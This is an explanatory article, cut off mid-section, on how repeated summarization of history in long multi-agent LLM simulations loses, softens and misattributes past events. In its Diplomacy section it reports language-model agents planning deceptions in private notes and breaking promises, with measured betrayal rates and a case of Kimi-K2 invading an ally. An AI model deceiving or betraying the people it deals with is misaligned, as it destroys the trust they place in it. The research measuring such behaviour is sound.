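# Cumulative drift when the history of a long multi-agent simulation is summarized again and again

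## Why long simulations run on summaries of their own past

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Researchers turn one into an agent by running it in a loop. Software describes a situation to the model, the model replies with a message or an action, and the software carries out the action and reports the result. In a cooperation experiment, several agents share an environment, such as a board game or a simulated town, and each can gain by working with the others or by letting them down. The agents make promises, trade, vote and form alliances. The researchers watch which models keep their promises and how relations within the group change, sometimes over weeks of simulated life.

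Later decisions in a long simulation should depend on earlier events. An agent whose partner cheated it on day 3 has reason to be wary on day 30. By then, however, the agent may see a summary written by a language model instead of the full history. As more history accumulates, a model condenses that summary again. Each new summary is based on the last one, including its mistakes, so the gap between the account and the actual events can grow, which is called cumulative drift.

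### Why agents do not simply read everything

A language model retains no information between calls. Anything that should influence its reply must be in the text the software sends, and the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can read at once, limits the length of that text. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Long runs fill this space quickly. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated towns of ten agents for 15 days. In one town, two agents together performed 8,168 logged actions. If each action took 100 tokens to describe (an assumed figure), the record of those two agents' actions would exceed 800,000 tokens, not counting the other eight agents.

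Cost is a constraint even when the whole history fits in the model's context window, because the software has to send the history again at every turn. If each turn adds d tokens, then over T turns the model reads d(1 + 2 + … + T) = dT(T + 1)/2 tokens, so a run twice as long costs roughly four times as much. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of everyday life, lists a price of 20 US cents per million input tokens for the model it used, and the price doubles once a single request exceeds 272,000 tokens. Text cached by the provider from an earlier call costs a tenth as much, which lowers the bill, but the total still grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

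Models also make poor use of long inputs that fit in the context window. In *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, Duffy (2025) describes how the team first had language models play the board game Diplomacy from complete tables of territories, units and possible moves, which grew longer each turn. The models acted at random, often against the rules, and games froze. The team replaced the tables with short plain-text summaries of what mattered at that moment. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the same project, reports that a small model gave more successful orders when the team removed the record of past orders from its prompt. They had noticed that models tended to follow earlier orders. In Gong and colleagues' simulation, the model did not consistently take relevant past events into account, even with the full history and explicit instructions to avoid earlier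 errors. A larger context window would therefore remove only part of the reason to summarize.

### The raw log, the shared record and private memory

A single run can produce several records of what happened, with different writers and readers. The raw log is the complete, unsummarized record of what the agents said and did and what the environment returned. The software writes it and researchers read it afterwards, but agents rarely see more than a recent part of it.

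The shared record is the environment's account of past events and the current state of the world, which the agents or the simulator read instead of the raw log. Ordinary code or a language model acting as narrator or reporter may write it. Private memory is the notes or summary that one agent keeps for itself. That agent normally writes them, and only that agent reads them. An error in private memory misleads its owner, who may still meet a partner who remembers events better. If the error is in the shared record, it reaches every agent that relies on the record, and those agents then tend to confirm it to one another.

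Each of these accounts can mix prose with exact state, meaning values that the software stores and copies without rewording, such as an army's position, a bank balance, or the number of votes for a proposal. Repeated summarizing puts the prose at risk. A sentence about why one agent gave another 7 credits may be lost or distorted after a hundred rewrites, even though the software still copies the balance exactly.

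### Two ways to bring a summary up to date

Suppose a model has already summarized the first part of a run and new events have since occurred. One way to continue is recursive summarization. The model receives the old summary together with the new history and writes a replacement for both:

S_t = C(S_{t−1}, Δ_t)

Here S_t is the summary after rewrite number t, Δ_t is the history since the previous rewrite, and C is the act of condensing, performed by a language model under some instruction and usually some limit on length. Writing out three steps shows the structure:

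S_3 = C(C(C(S_0, Δ_1), Δ_2), Δ_3)

Events from the first stretch have now passed through C three times. After t rewrites they have passed through it t times, and only the first rewrite worked from their original wording. Coding assistants and other agent software do this kind of rewriting when the context window fills up, and it is called context compaction.

The alternative is fresh summarization, in which the model goes back to the raw log each time:

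S_t = C(Δ_1, Δ_2, …, Δ_t)

Every event then passes through C once, however long the run has lasted.

In an invented example, Ana promises Ben ten sacks of grain and delivers four. The first summary gives both numbers, but at the next rewrite the model, short of space, writes only that Ana delivered less than she had promised. Under recursive summarization, later summaries can then include the figure four only if an agent mentions it again or the model guesses it. Under fresh summarization, the figure is still in the raw log that the model uses for the following rewrite, so the model may restore it. Fresh summaries contain mistakes too, but the next one does not have to start from them.

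The recursive method is popular because each rewrite reads only one summary and one stretch of new history, so the compute it needs is low and stays about the same throughout the run. Summarizing from scratch after t stretches means reading all t of them, and at some point they outgrow the context window. An engineer can then split the log into parts, have a model summarize each part, and merge the results. This way an event is rewritten twice before it reaches the final text, while the recursive method would have rewritten it dozens of times by then. Many systems instead show the agent a summary of the distant past together with the last few days in full.

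### A worked case: negotiating and ordering in Diplomacy

Diplomacy suits research on cooperation because the game depends on promises that no rule enforces. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026, conference version) describes a game in which up to seven players compete for pre-First World War Europe, and a player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate and then simultaneously issue orders to their armies and fleets, and chance plays no part in the result.

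The harness, the software that runs the game and supplies the models with text, splits each turn into stages. First the agents exchange messages, either privately or with everyone, for three rounds in the benchmark games. The harness then prompts each agent to summarize the talks. This prompt contains the state of the board, a summary of the agent's private diary, the messages of the round, the agent's current goals and relationships, and the warning "You will not see the full negotiation log in the order decision phase". The agent must therefore include in its summary whatever its "future self" will need.

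In its four-part answer, the agent summarizes the outcomes and agreements, lists the moves it intends to make, labels each rival on a five-step scale from Enemy to Ally, and updates its goals. Under intentions, it must note which moves it has agreed to with others and whether it means to carry them out. A plan to deceive is therefore written plainly in the agent's private memory while no other player knows of it.

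When the agent chooses its orders, its prompt combines two kinds of material. The game engine supplies the exact part: the location of every unit, the owner of every supply centre, the legal orders and the orders of earlier turns with their results. The agent's own earlier writing supplies the rest, namely its goals, its relationship labels and recent entries from its diary. (The printed template also has a slot for the messages of the round, which sits oddly with the warning that the log will be gone.)

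Goals and relationship labels follow the recursive scheme closely. Each turn, the system produces new labels from the old ones and the new messages, then uses them as input on the next turn. The diary is harder to classify. Duffy recalls that the system generated summaries from the diaries, picking out what had happened at each turn, and the prompts refer both to a "private diary summary" and to recent entries. Neither shows whether each new diary summary builds on the previous summary or on the original entries. In a long game, early promises would be rewritten many times in the first case and very few times in the second. The harness therefore shows clearly that agents act on condensed negotiations, but it is not a confirmed example of recursive summarization of a whole game.

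The harness keeps an exact record of the board but condenses the talk. This matters a good deal for the study of betrayal, because a promise and the act that breaks it are kept in different kinds of record. In one game that Duffy and colleagues describe, the model Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened in the autumn of 1906 to attack Italy unless it withdrew two armies. If Italy did so, France would move one of its own armies to Tuscany and the two could discuss a demilitarized zone in the Alps. Italy complied in full, but France invaded in the spring of 1908. The order history records the Italian withdrawal and the French attack exactly. The offer that connects them appears only in messages from a year and a half before the attack, and in whatever the two players' notes have kept of those messages.

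The players had to judge one another largely from notes, but the researchers counted betrayals from the original messages, so their figures don't depend on any agent's summary. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises a player made in negotiation, and another compared them with the orders that immediately followed. Over eight games per model, the average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. These figures are rough because repeated judgements of the same messages agreed only moderately (84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5, which corrects for agreement by chance).

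Promises can also form part of the exact state. Softmax's Diplomacy environment for language models, another of its kind, lets players attach pledges that software can check, such as a pledge to keep out of a province. When a player breaks a pledge, the environment records a "stab" and marks it on the map. It does not track promises made only in ordinary prose this way. Each player also receives the last two years of play, the messages sent to it and its private notes.

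### How other long simulations store the past

Generative Agents, a 2023 project at Stanford University, set the pattern for much of the later work. Its agents lived in a simulated village called Smallville for between one and seven simulated days, according to Akkil and colleagues. Each agent had its own private memory stream, a running list of its experiences, each scored for importance. Through a process called reflection, the agent drew more general conclusions from items on the list. These conclusions were added to the list without replacing the experiences behind them, and later conclusions could build on earlier ones.

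Emergence World, the platform of Akkil and colleagues, uses more kinds of storage and ran for longer. (The 15 days are real-time days in the authors' comparison with earlier projects and days of simulated time in their description of the experiment; the town's clock follows New York time.) Its raw log is a database that holds every action, line of dialogue, memory, vote and proposal. Agents have three forms of private memory:

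- an episodic record with timestamps, which the software writes as events unfold and which the agent searches;
- a diary that the agent writes and rereads;
- a file on each relationship, with labels for such things as alliance and trust.

At every turn the software builds a prompt from stored memories, dated summaries of past experiences and conversations, and the full text of recent conversations. The dates suggest that each summary covers a separate period, so an old event would be summarized only once. If the platform later merges old summaries into new ones, the event would be summarized more than once. The published prompt is consistent with both possibilities. Agents can also delete their memories or share one with a neighbour, so a distorted memory could be removed or spread to another agent.

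The town also has a shared record. At the end of each day a separate language model, the News Reporter Agent, reviews the day's events and writes a newspaper, described as a "shared narrative record". Each edition starts from that day's events, not from the previous edition, so the newspaper is condensed but not recursive. The constitution and vote results are stored exactly, so researchers can check agents' claims about them against the database. In one town an agent named Flora announced that Article 15 of the constitution was in force when the proposal had failed. The error was visible to anyone with access to the table of proposals, but not to a resident who relied on her announcement.

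Gong and colleagues put more of the past into structured form. Their main simulation followed ten people through 60 days with six time slots a day, producing 3,600 action records. For each person, the software keeps a history of changes to goals, plans and interests, and rebuilds the current state from it when needed. Facts about the world sit in a common store, and a person learns of a change only when it becomes visible to them. In each slot, everyone acts on the same frozen copy of the world, and the software then merges the results. A language model decides whether an action succeeds and what follows from it, so the contents are not objective even though they are stored exactly, but no later rewrite alters those decisions.

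This design shortens the history in only one place, the older part of the prompt. There, the software keeps only the latest complete progress report for each goal and drops the reports it replaced. Recent records stay unchanged, and the full stream of events remains on file for auditing. The prompt no longer includes the steps that led to the current state, such as a failed attempt that preceded a success.

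For comparison, the team ran versions of the same 60 days without this machinery. In one, the model saw the entire history each day, and in another it saw a summary it maintained itself plus the last three days of records. The summary version scored lower than the full-history version on whether people's behaviour followed from their past experience (47.8 against 56.5 out of 100), but higher on whether chains of events progressed coherently (84.6 against 71.3). Each version ran only once and a language model did the scoring, so small differences mean little, but the results don't support the idea that a summary makes every aspect of a simulation worse.

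Questions about particular past events gave a much clearer result. Gong and colleagues wrote 80 multiple-choice questions about the 60 days, with four options each. Half were easy questions that a single record could answer, and half were hard questions that required records from a longer period or from several people. The model gpt-6-luna answered 100% of the easy questions and 93.3% of the hard ones correctly when it could read the full history. Under conditions closer to those of an agent in a long run, it read the records in order, updated compressed notes as it went, and answered from the notes and the last three days. Its score fell to 65.0% on the easy questions and 35.0% on the hard ones, where guessing would yield 25%. The questions all concern one artificial history. The experiment also had no condition in which the model summarized the complete log in a single pass, so the drop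 combines the loss any short summary would cause with the loss caused by repeatedly rewriting the notes.

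## What cumulative drift is and why errors compound

Even a fresh summary leaves something out. To isolate cumulative drift, the further loss that comes from building each summary on the last, a researcher can compare the recursive summary with a fresh one of the same length:

drift after t rewrites = e(S_t) − e(F_t)

Here S_t is the recursive summary, F_t is the fresh one, and e is the share of probe questions that a reader of the summary answers wrongly. Probe questions are about past events, and the researcher knows the answers from the raw log. If readers get 40% wrong from the recursive summary and 25% wrong from the fresh one, repeated rewriting accounts for 15 percentage points. The other 25 points are the error expected from any summary of that length by that model.

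### Four kinds of error

An error rate does not show what went wrong. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, uses the name "summarization drift" for a process in which each round of compression drops rare details until only a "sanitized, generic version of history" remains. Du's example is an instruction on the first day never to call a production database directly. It may survive one compression and disappear by the third, after which the agent calls the database. That is an omission. A record of promises and betrayals can also go wrong while the event stays in the text, so it helps to separate four kinds of error:

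- omission, where an event, a number or a statement disappears from the record;
- softening, where a harmful act stays in the record but sounds milder, less deliberate or less clearly someone's doing;
- certainty inflation, where a hedged or second-hand report turns into a flat statement of fact;
- changed attribution, where an act, a statement or a motive moves to the wrong person, or to nobody in particular.

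This constructed example contains all four. Ana, Bo and Cy fish in the same lake and each pledge to take at most 10 fish. Bo takes 25. He tells Cy that he did it for profit and tells Ana that it was an accident. A model then summarizes the events three times, each time using the previous summary and some uneventful new days.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Raw log, in brief | Ana, Bo and Cy each pledge to take at most 10 fish. Bo takes 25. Bo tells Cy that he wanted the profit. Bo tells Ana that it was an accident. |
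| Summary 1 | The fishers agreed to take at most 10 fish each. Bo took 25 and told Ana that it was an accident. |
| Summary 2 | The fishers agreed on a quota of 10 fish each, which Bo accidentally exceeded. |
| Summary 3 | The fishers have worked together well since an early misunderstanding about quotas. |

Summary 1 contains no false statement, but it omits what Bo told Cy, which was the only evidence against an accident. Summary 2 states Bo's excuse as fact (certainty inflation) and drops the number 25, so the text would fit a catch of 11 equally well. Summary 3 softens the broken pledge into a misunderstanding. It also changes the attribution by dropping Bo's name, so Ana and Cy, who kept to the quota, now seem to share the fault.

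No single step looks badly wrong compared with the text it summarizes. Someone who exceeds a quota by accident may well have misunderstood it, so Summary 3 is a loose but arguable paraphrase of Summary 2. The problem becomes visible only in a comparison with the raw log, so the definition measures drift against the log rather than the previous summary.

The log records that Bo gave two explanations, but not which of them was true. A summary stating that Bo overfished for profit would also overstate certainty, though it would be harsher on Bo. A faithful summary keeps both explanations and who heard each one. The kinds of error also overlap. The word "misunderstanding" both softens the act and spreads the blame, so a researcher who counts errors has to decide whether to count it once or twice.

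Readers can catch an omission more easily than the other kinds of error. They can notice that a motive is missing from the record and ask about it, but if they read that something was wrongly described as done "accidentally", they have no reason to doubt it.

### Problems that look like drift

An agent can fail to use an old event that is still in its prompt. Du notes that language models recall information in the middle of a long text less reliably than information at the beginning or end. A text search can distinguish this from drift by showing whether a record such as "Bo took 25" is still in the prompt. If it is, the agent read it badly. Poor reading can also cause drift, because the model that writes a summary has to read a long stretch of history first, and any event it overlooks drops out of every later summary.

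The agents may also have changed. If Bo keeps to 10 fish a day for the next month, a summary that calls him reliable is accurate about his recent conduct. A researcher with only the summaries could not tell whether Bo's behavior had improved or the summaries had just made it look better, but the raw log would show which. An error in the record can also change what agents do, because an agent's memory influences its actions, which then supply the next entries in memory. Du writes that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream". If Ana reads about a misunderstanding and lends Bo her net, she really does trust him, and a later summary that mentions her trust is correct. The only error is still in the account of Bo's catch.

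Model collapse, despite its similar name, has a different cause. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, describe it as the progressive degradation of language models trained on their own output. In their experiment, a model wrote 50,000 passages, the team trained the original base model on them, and the newly trained model wrote the next 50,000. The cycle ran for ten generations. Training changed the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, whereas an agent system that rewrites a summary doesn't change them. Given the raw log again, the same model can write as good a summary as it did on the first day, but a collapsed model needs new training.

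### A betrayal that the victim has forgiven

Suppose Ana learns the truth, Bo apologizes and Ana forgives him. They fish together for weeks without trouble, and the next summary mentions neither the overfishing nor the apology. One could defend the omission because people who have made peace often stop bringing up the offence, and a record that repeats it every morning might restart the quarrel.

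By the definition above, the summary has still omitted something. The omission counts as cumulative drift if a fresh summary of the same length would have kept the episode. Otherwise, it is an ordinary result of writing briefly. Forgiveness changes how Ana treats Bo, but not what Bo did. Ana's forgiveness speaks only for Ana, and Cy, who relies on the same shared record, may feel differently. The omission also hides the reconciliation, which may be the most cooperative event in the run.

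How much the omission matters is a separate question, and rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compression that loses information, offers a way to answer it. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, apply the theory to the memory of language models and agents. They describe compaction as a choice of C that minimizes

E[ℓ(U(C(H), Q), Y)], subject to rate(C(H)) ≤ B

H is the history, and C(H) is the shortened version, which must fit a size budget B. The model U later answers a question Q from the shortened version, and ℓ is the penalty for any difference from the correct answer Y. E is the average over the histories and questions that may occur. How much a lost detail matters therefore depends on the questions people will ask. The forgiven betrayal hardly matters for predicting whether Ana will go out with Bo tomorrow, but a newcomer asking whether Bo has ever broken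 a pledge, or a researcher counting broken pledges, needs it.

The summarizing model has to choose what to keep before it knows the question, which can mean storing much more. Suppose each of 64 pledges had an even chance of ending broken, and someone will later ask about one of them. A summarizer that knows which pledge it will be has to store only one yes-or-no answer, while one that doesn't know must store all 64 to be sure of answering correctly. Colaco and Lahjouji put the extra storage at the entropy of the question, which here is the six yes-or-no answers needed to pick one pledge out of 64, but in this case the actual extra is 63. For the fishers, a short line such as "Bo broke his pledge, and Ana later forgave him" would answer most of the likely questions.

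### Why a later summary cannot recover what is gone

Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The mutual information I(E; S) is the average number of bits about the old events E that a reader gains from the summary S. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, state the rule that applies here, the data-processing inequality. If X, Y and Z form a Markov chain, meaning that Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). For a series of summaries, this gives

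I(E; S_t) ≤ I(E; S_{t−1}) ≤ … ≤ I(E; S_1)

The proof takes two lines. One can split the information that two successive summaries jointly carry about E in two ways:

I(E; S_{t−1}, S_t) = I(E; S_{t−1}) + I(E; S_t | S_{t−1})

I(E; S_{t−1}, S_t) = I(E; S_t) + I(E; S_{t−1} | S_t)

The last term of the first line is zero because the new summary contains nothing about the old events beyond what the earlier summary supplied. The last term of the second line cannot be negative. So I(E; S_t) cannot exceed I(E; S_{t−1}).

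Using a stronger model or telling it to be accurate can't recover the number of fish Bo took once Summary 2 has left it out. A model working from Summary 2 may correctly guess 25, but it would make the same guess in a run where he took 18. Averaged over all the runs that could have led to Summary 2, the guess adds no information about how many he took.

The inequality gives the direction of drift but not its speed. A model that copies the sentence about Bo word for word loses nothing, however often it does so. Estimating the speed requires an assumption about the rewrites, and the simplest is that each one keeps a given detail with the same probability p. The detail then survives t rewrites with probability p^t. If p is 0.95, the detail has a 60% chance of surviving 10 rewrites, 36% for 20 and 8% for 50. Errors compound in the sense that a loss rate that looks harmless in one rewrite applies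 again to whatever remains.

Some details survive rewriting better than others. A death may pass through every rewrite almost unchanged while the size of a catch disappears at once. When details differ in this way, average retention falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Colaco and Lahjouji predict a different curve for summaries that overwrite the original, with task errors growing faster than linearly with the number of rewrites. Steady loss alone would not produce that curve, because each rewrite leaves fewer details to lose. Their prediction requires another mechanism, such as early mistakes that lead to worse rewrites or actions later.

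They also derive a limit that depends on the size of the memory. If answering a question takes more bits than the memory holds, the probability of a wrong answer is at least

(H(Y|Q) − B − 1) / log₂ N

where H(Y|Q) is the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known, B is the memory in bits and N is the number of possible answers. With 16 equally likely answers, the uncertainty is 4 bits, and a one-bit memory leads to errors at least (4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 50% of the time. Written summaries are rarely so cramped. At about one bit per letter, a common estimate for English, 300 words hold well over a thousand bits, which is ample for listing who kept each of 64 pledges. When a summary of that length loses a betrayal, the usual cause is the model's choice of what to keep and how to word it, and not a hard limit on space.

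A fixed-length summary has less space for each day as the run goes on. At 500 words, a summary of 50 days has an average of ten words per day. This is not drift in itself, because fresh summaries written from the full history have the same limit. But a fresh summary can restore a detail that seemed minor at rewrite 5 and matters at rewrite 40.

### When agents mention an old event again

The chain of inequalities holds only if nothing but the previous summary connects the new summary to the old events. In a running simulation, the model also receives new history, Δ_t, and people in that history may talk about the past. The correct bound then has an extra term:

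I(E; S_t) ≤ I(E; S_{t−1}) + I(E; Δ_t | S_{t−1})

The extra term is the information about the old events that the new history contains and the previous summary lacks. If Cy remembers the conversation and remarks on day 20 that Bo had wanted the profit, the term is positive and the lost motive can return to the record. The environment may also provide evidence. Bo took 15 fish more than he had promised, and if the software keeps an exact count of the lake's stock, the count still reflects the missing fish after the agents stop talking about them.

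Whether such a reminder helps depends on where it comes from. Cy's private memory may also have been rewritten several times, and the inequality applies to those rewrites too, so Cy cannot contribute more about that day than the memory still holds. Ana may have no memory of her own and may only have read Summary 2. If she then refers to "Bo's accident", she adds no information, but her remark looks like a witness's account in the new history. When writing the next summary, the summarizer may treat her remark as confirmation of Summary 2, even though Summary 2 was her only source.

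Mutual information also measures dependence, not truth. If a reader knows that an agent always reports the opposite of what happened, the agent's reports are as informative as an honest witness's. A model writing a summary usually lacks that information, so the bound can rise while the record becomes less accurate.

### What fills the gap

The data-processing inequality explains why lost details stay lost, but not why "misunderstanding" appears in their place. Research on iterated learning offers one explanation. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied chains in which each learner sees data, infers a hypothesis about what produced it, and generates new data for the next learner. Their learners are Bayesian, so they weigh the data against a prior, the probability they gave each hypothesis before seeing the data. In a chain of summaries,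 the old summary corresponds to the data, the model's reading of what happened corresponds to the hypothesis, and the new summary corresponds to the data for the next round.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that if each learner picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability given the data, the chance that a learner late in the chain picks a particular hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, regardless of what the first learner saw. This happens however much data the learners pass on, although richer data can slow it.

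They worked the arithmetic through for two languages, and the same formula fits two versions of the fishing record. Suppose that each rewrite turns "betrayal" into "misunderstanding" with probability 0.10, and turns "misunderstanding" back into "betrayal" with probability 0.02 (both numbers are invented). In the long run, the record reads "betrayal" with probability

0.02 / (0.10 + 0.02) ≈ 17%

A record that starts with the betrayal still contains it 40% of the time after 10 rewrites and 18% of the time after 30. A record that starts with an honest misunderstanding contains a betrayal 17% of the time after 30 rewrites. By then, a betrayal is about as likely to appear whether or not the fisher committed one, because the text reflects the model's tendencies rather than what happened at the lake.

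Quantities and shades of meaning can slide gradually in the same way. Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, build on experiments from 1932 in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people redraw a picture from memory, each working from the previous person's drawing. An Egyptian hieroglyph resembling an owl turned into a cat. In the model of Xu and Griffiths, each reproduction is on average a compromise:

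next value = λ × (last value) + (1 − λ) × (prior mean)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and is smaller when people see or remember less clearly. With a prior mean of 10 fish and a λ of 0.8, a catch of 25 becomes 22 on average after one retelling, 19.6 after two, about 15 after five and under 12 after ten. Each person in the chain behaves sensibly, because leaning towards the typical value makes a noisy memory more accurate on average. But people also correct for noise that earlier people have already corrected for, and the repeated corrections wipe out the original value. Language models usually copy a printed number exactly, so this example applies better to impressions, such as how serious a breach was, than to digits.

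### How well the premises fit language models

The proof assumes that every learner has the same prior. This nearly holds when one model writes all the summaries under one prompt, but not when a run mixes models or switches to a new version halfway. According to the *Iterated Learning* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, what happens in communities whose members have different biases is still an open question.

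It also assumes Bayesian reasoning. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tested how far this carries over to a language model. They gave GPT-4 a man's current age, asked it to predict his lifespan, drew a new age at random between 1 and that prediction, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for this question and others like it. The answers settled into stable distributions after about 2 steps for lifespans and 11 for film earnings, and these distributions resembled those earlier studies had obtained from people. Summaries should settle far more slowly, because a summarizing model receives a whole text with instructions to preserve it, while in this experiment only a random age passed from one step to the next.

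A language model may not have a single coherent prior. Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, point out that BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, learns a separate prediction for each gap, and that these predictions may not fit together into a single distribution over sentences. Models that write from left to right, as current chatbots usually do, avoid this problem. But the proof also requires that the way a model infers events from a summary match the way it summarizes events, and nothing guarantees this for left-to-right models. The general pattern may not depend on strict Bayesian reasoning, though. Guo and colleagues cite work that found similar dynamics in non-Bayesian learners, since these learners also learned imperfectly and imperfectly reproduced what they had learned.

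Convergence to the prior requires learners to choose hypotheses at random, in proportion to their probability. Griffiths and Kalish found that if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis, the outcome depends on both the prior and how much information passes between learners. A mild preference can then become a consistent choice. For example, a model that assigns "misunderstanding" a 60% probability, given a vague old summary, would write it every time instead of 60% of the time.

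The assumption that fits worst is that learners receive nothing from outside the chain. In *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony*, Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014) note that learners no longer converge to the prior once they also get data from the world, and that the result then depends on what they tell one another. They report an earlier study by Beppu and Griffiths that tested two versions of such a chain. In the first, people passed on examples that the next person could not distinguish from real observations, and those at the end of the chain did no better than someone learning alone. In the second, people passed on their full beliefs, including their doubts, and eventually converged on the truth.

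Whalen and colleagues tested an intermediate case. Participants sorted eight blocks into two categories after seeing a few of them tested. Each also received the previous participant's complete sorting, but not how sure that person had been. Accuracy generally improved over the early generations and then levelled off. Certainty inflation similarly removes information about how sure a summary's source was. Summary 1 leaves room for doubt because it reports the accident as something Bo told Ana. If Cy later mentions the profit, the two statements are compatible. Summary 2 passes on only the conclusion, so Cy's remark contradicts something recorded as fact.

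A damaged message can be worse than none. Prystawski and colleagues simulated a chain of learners who estimated the odds of three outcomes. Each learner made one new observation and passed its belief to the next through a channel of limited capacity. With more than about 10 bits per handover, the chain learned almost as well as with perfect communication. Below about 7 bits, later generations did worse than the first and never recovered, and a chain passing on 2 or 3 bits ended up worse than one passing on nothing. The cause was a kind of false confidence: at zero capacity, a learner usually started as if it had already seen all three outcomes equally often, a belief that takes more evidence to overturn than an open mind does. The thresholds are specific to this small task, and its learners took the received belief at face value. An agent is in much the same position when it reads a confident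 summary that gives no sign of what is missing.

These learners could always observe again what they wanted to know. Lasting traits in a simulated town or fishery can also be observed again. If Bo is greedy, he will probably overfish again, and new events can correct a record that has come to understate his greed. But what he said to Cy on one particular day will not happen again. Once it has left the raw text in the model's context, only somebody's memory or a physical trace can bring it back. Convergence towards the model's expectations is therefore a reasonable forecast for one-off events that nobody mentions any more, but a poor one for continuing conduct.

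### Chains that settle and chains that do not

Even without new events, the starting text stops affecting a chain's later texts only if the chain is ergodic. Roughly, this means that every text can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not follow a regular cycle. If some texts reproduce themselves exactly, the chain can get stuck in one of them, and which one may depend on the starting text. In the earlier calculation, if "misunderstanding" never turned back into "betrayal", every record would end up stuck at "misunderstanding".

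Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, looked for this behaviour directly. They took 150 opening sentences from each of three collections (book texts, film scripts and BBC news) and had a model rephrase each sentence 50 times. Each call received only the instruction and the previous output. The four models tested were GPT-4o-mini and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

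When the models always chose the most probable next word, the chains typically reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle within a few steps. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Llama-3.1-8B, given the same opening, alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". These endpoints are attractors, states that texts converge towards under repeated rewriting. Llama's first rewrite also dropped the word "we", a small change of attribution that persisted through all the steps shown.

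Most chains behaved differently when the models chose words with some randomness, as is common in practice. The team extended those runs to 500 rewrites with GPT-4o-mini. Over the last 50 rewrites, only 5% to 11% of the chains, depending on the collection, were down to three or fewer different sentences, while 66% to 76% were still producing sentences new to the chain. Alternating between two models or several prompts increased the variety, though some sentences still recurred. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated exactly, but individual sentences often did.

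Repeated summaries of long simulations are therefore unlikely to reach the same final text in every run. A more limited result does carry over. Geng and colleagues show that when two different distributions of starting texts go through the same rewriting process, the statistical distance between them cannot grow. Suppose Bo cheated in one run and really did misread the rule in another. Without outside input, rewriting cannot make the two records easier to tell apart, and it may leave them identical.

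However, Geng and colleagues counted exact wordings, which are a poor guide to accuracy. A chain can reword a text at every step and still keep the facts straight, and a record that has stopped changing may have settled on a wrong account. Rephrasing is also easier to do accurately than summarizing, because it does not require the model to shorten the text or fit in new events.

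## How much is lost as rewrites accumulate

How much of its past a simulation has lost depends more on the number of rewrites than on the number of simulated days. To convert one into the other, suppose that the agents and the environment together produce 20,000 tokens of history a day, and that the software rewrites the record whenever 84,000 new tokens have built up. (A system that compacts at 100,000 tokens has about that much room for new history if the instructions and the previous summary take up the other 16,000.) A rewrite then happens every 4.2 days, and a 365-day run has

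365 × 20,000 / 84,000 ≈ 87 rewrites

Under the same assumptions, a 15-day run would go through only three rewrites and a 60-day run through 14.

### If every rewrite lost the same share

If each rewrite keeps a given fact with the same probability p, as assumed earlier, and p is 0.95, a fact from the first day survives all 87 rewrites with probability

0.95^87 ≈ 0.012

or about 1%. Most of the history is younger than that. The latest stretch has gone through one rewrite, the stretch before it through two, and so on back to the first day. Retention, the share of facts in the raw log that a reader can still recover from the current summary, is the average over all n stretches:

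retention = (p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n = p(1 − pⁿ) / (n(1 − p))

With p = 0.95 and n = 87, this gives 0.95 × 0.988 / (87 × 0.05), or about 22%.

As the run grows longer, the sum in brackets approaches p/(1 − p), which is 19 when p is 0.95. The summary therefore never holds more than 19 stretches' worth of facts, or about 80 days of history, and half of those facts come from the last two months. Doubling the run to two years would cut retention to 11%. Small changes in p also matter a great deal over 87 rewrites:

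| Chance that a fact survives one rewrite | First-day fact after 87 rewrites | Whole history |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 42% | 66% |

It is doubtful that p stays the same across rewrites. A fact's first rewrite turns the raw log into a summary, which is usually several times shorter. Later rewrites start from text that is already short and contains only what an earlier model call kept. The first rewrite therefore probably does more damage than later ones, which can be checked with measurements from real chains.

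Colaco and Lahjouji observe that researchers almost never measure repeated compaction, and this seems to be true of the shared records in cooperation experiments too. The best data come from coding assistants. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all summarize recursively, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026).

### Three rewrites of a coding conversation

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) asked the same questions about a conversation after each of three rewrites. Claude Sonnet 4 generated ten software-development conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens and extracted 1,146 test questions from them. Each cycle summarized the current text to a sixth of its length, then added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then used the summary and the new work to answer the questions about the original conversation.

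With the full original conversation in its prompt, the small model answered 90.1% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 43.2% after one cycle and 36.8% after three. But it also got 11.8% right with no conversation at all, since some answers are easy to guess. To remove the effect of guessing, one can measure how far each score lies between this floor and the full-conversation ceiling:

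corrected retention = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

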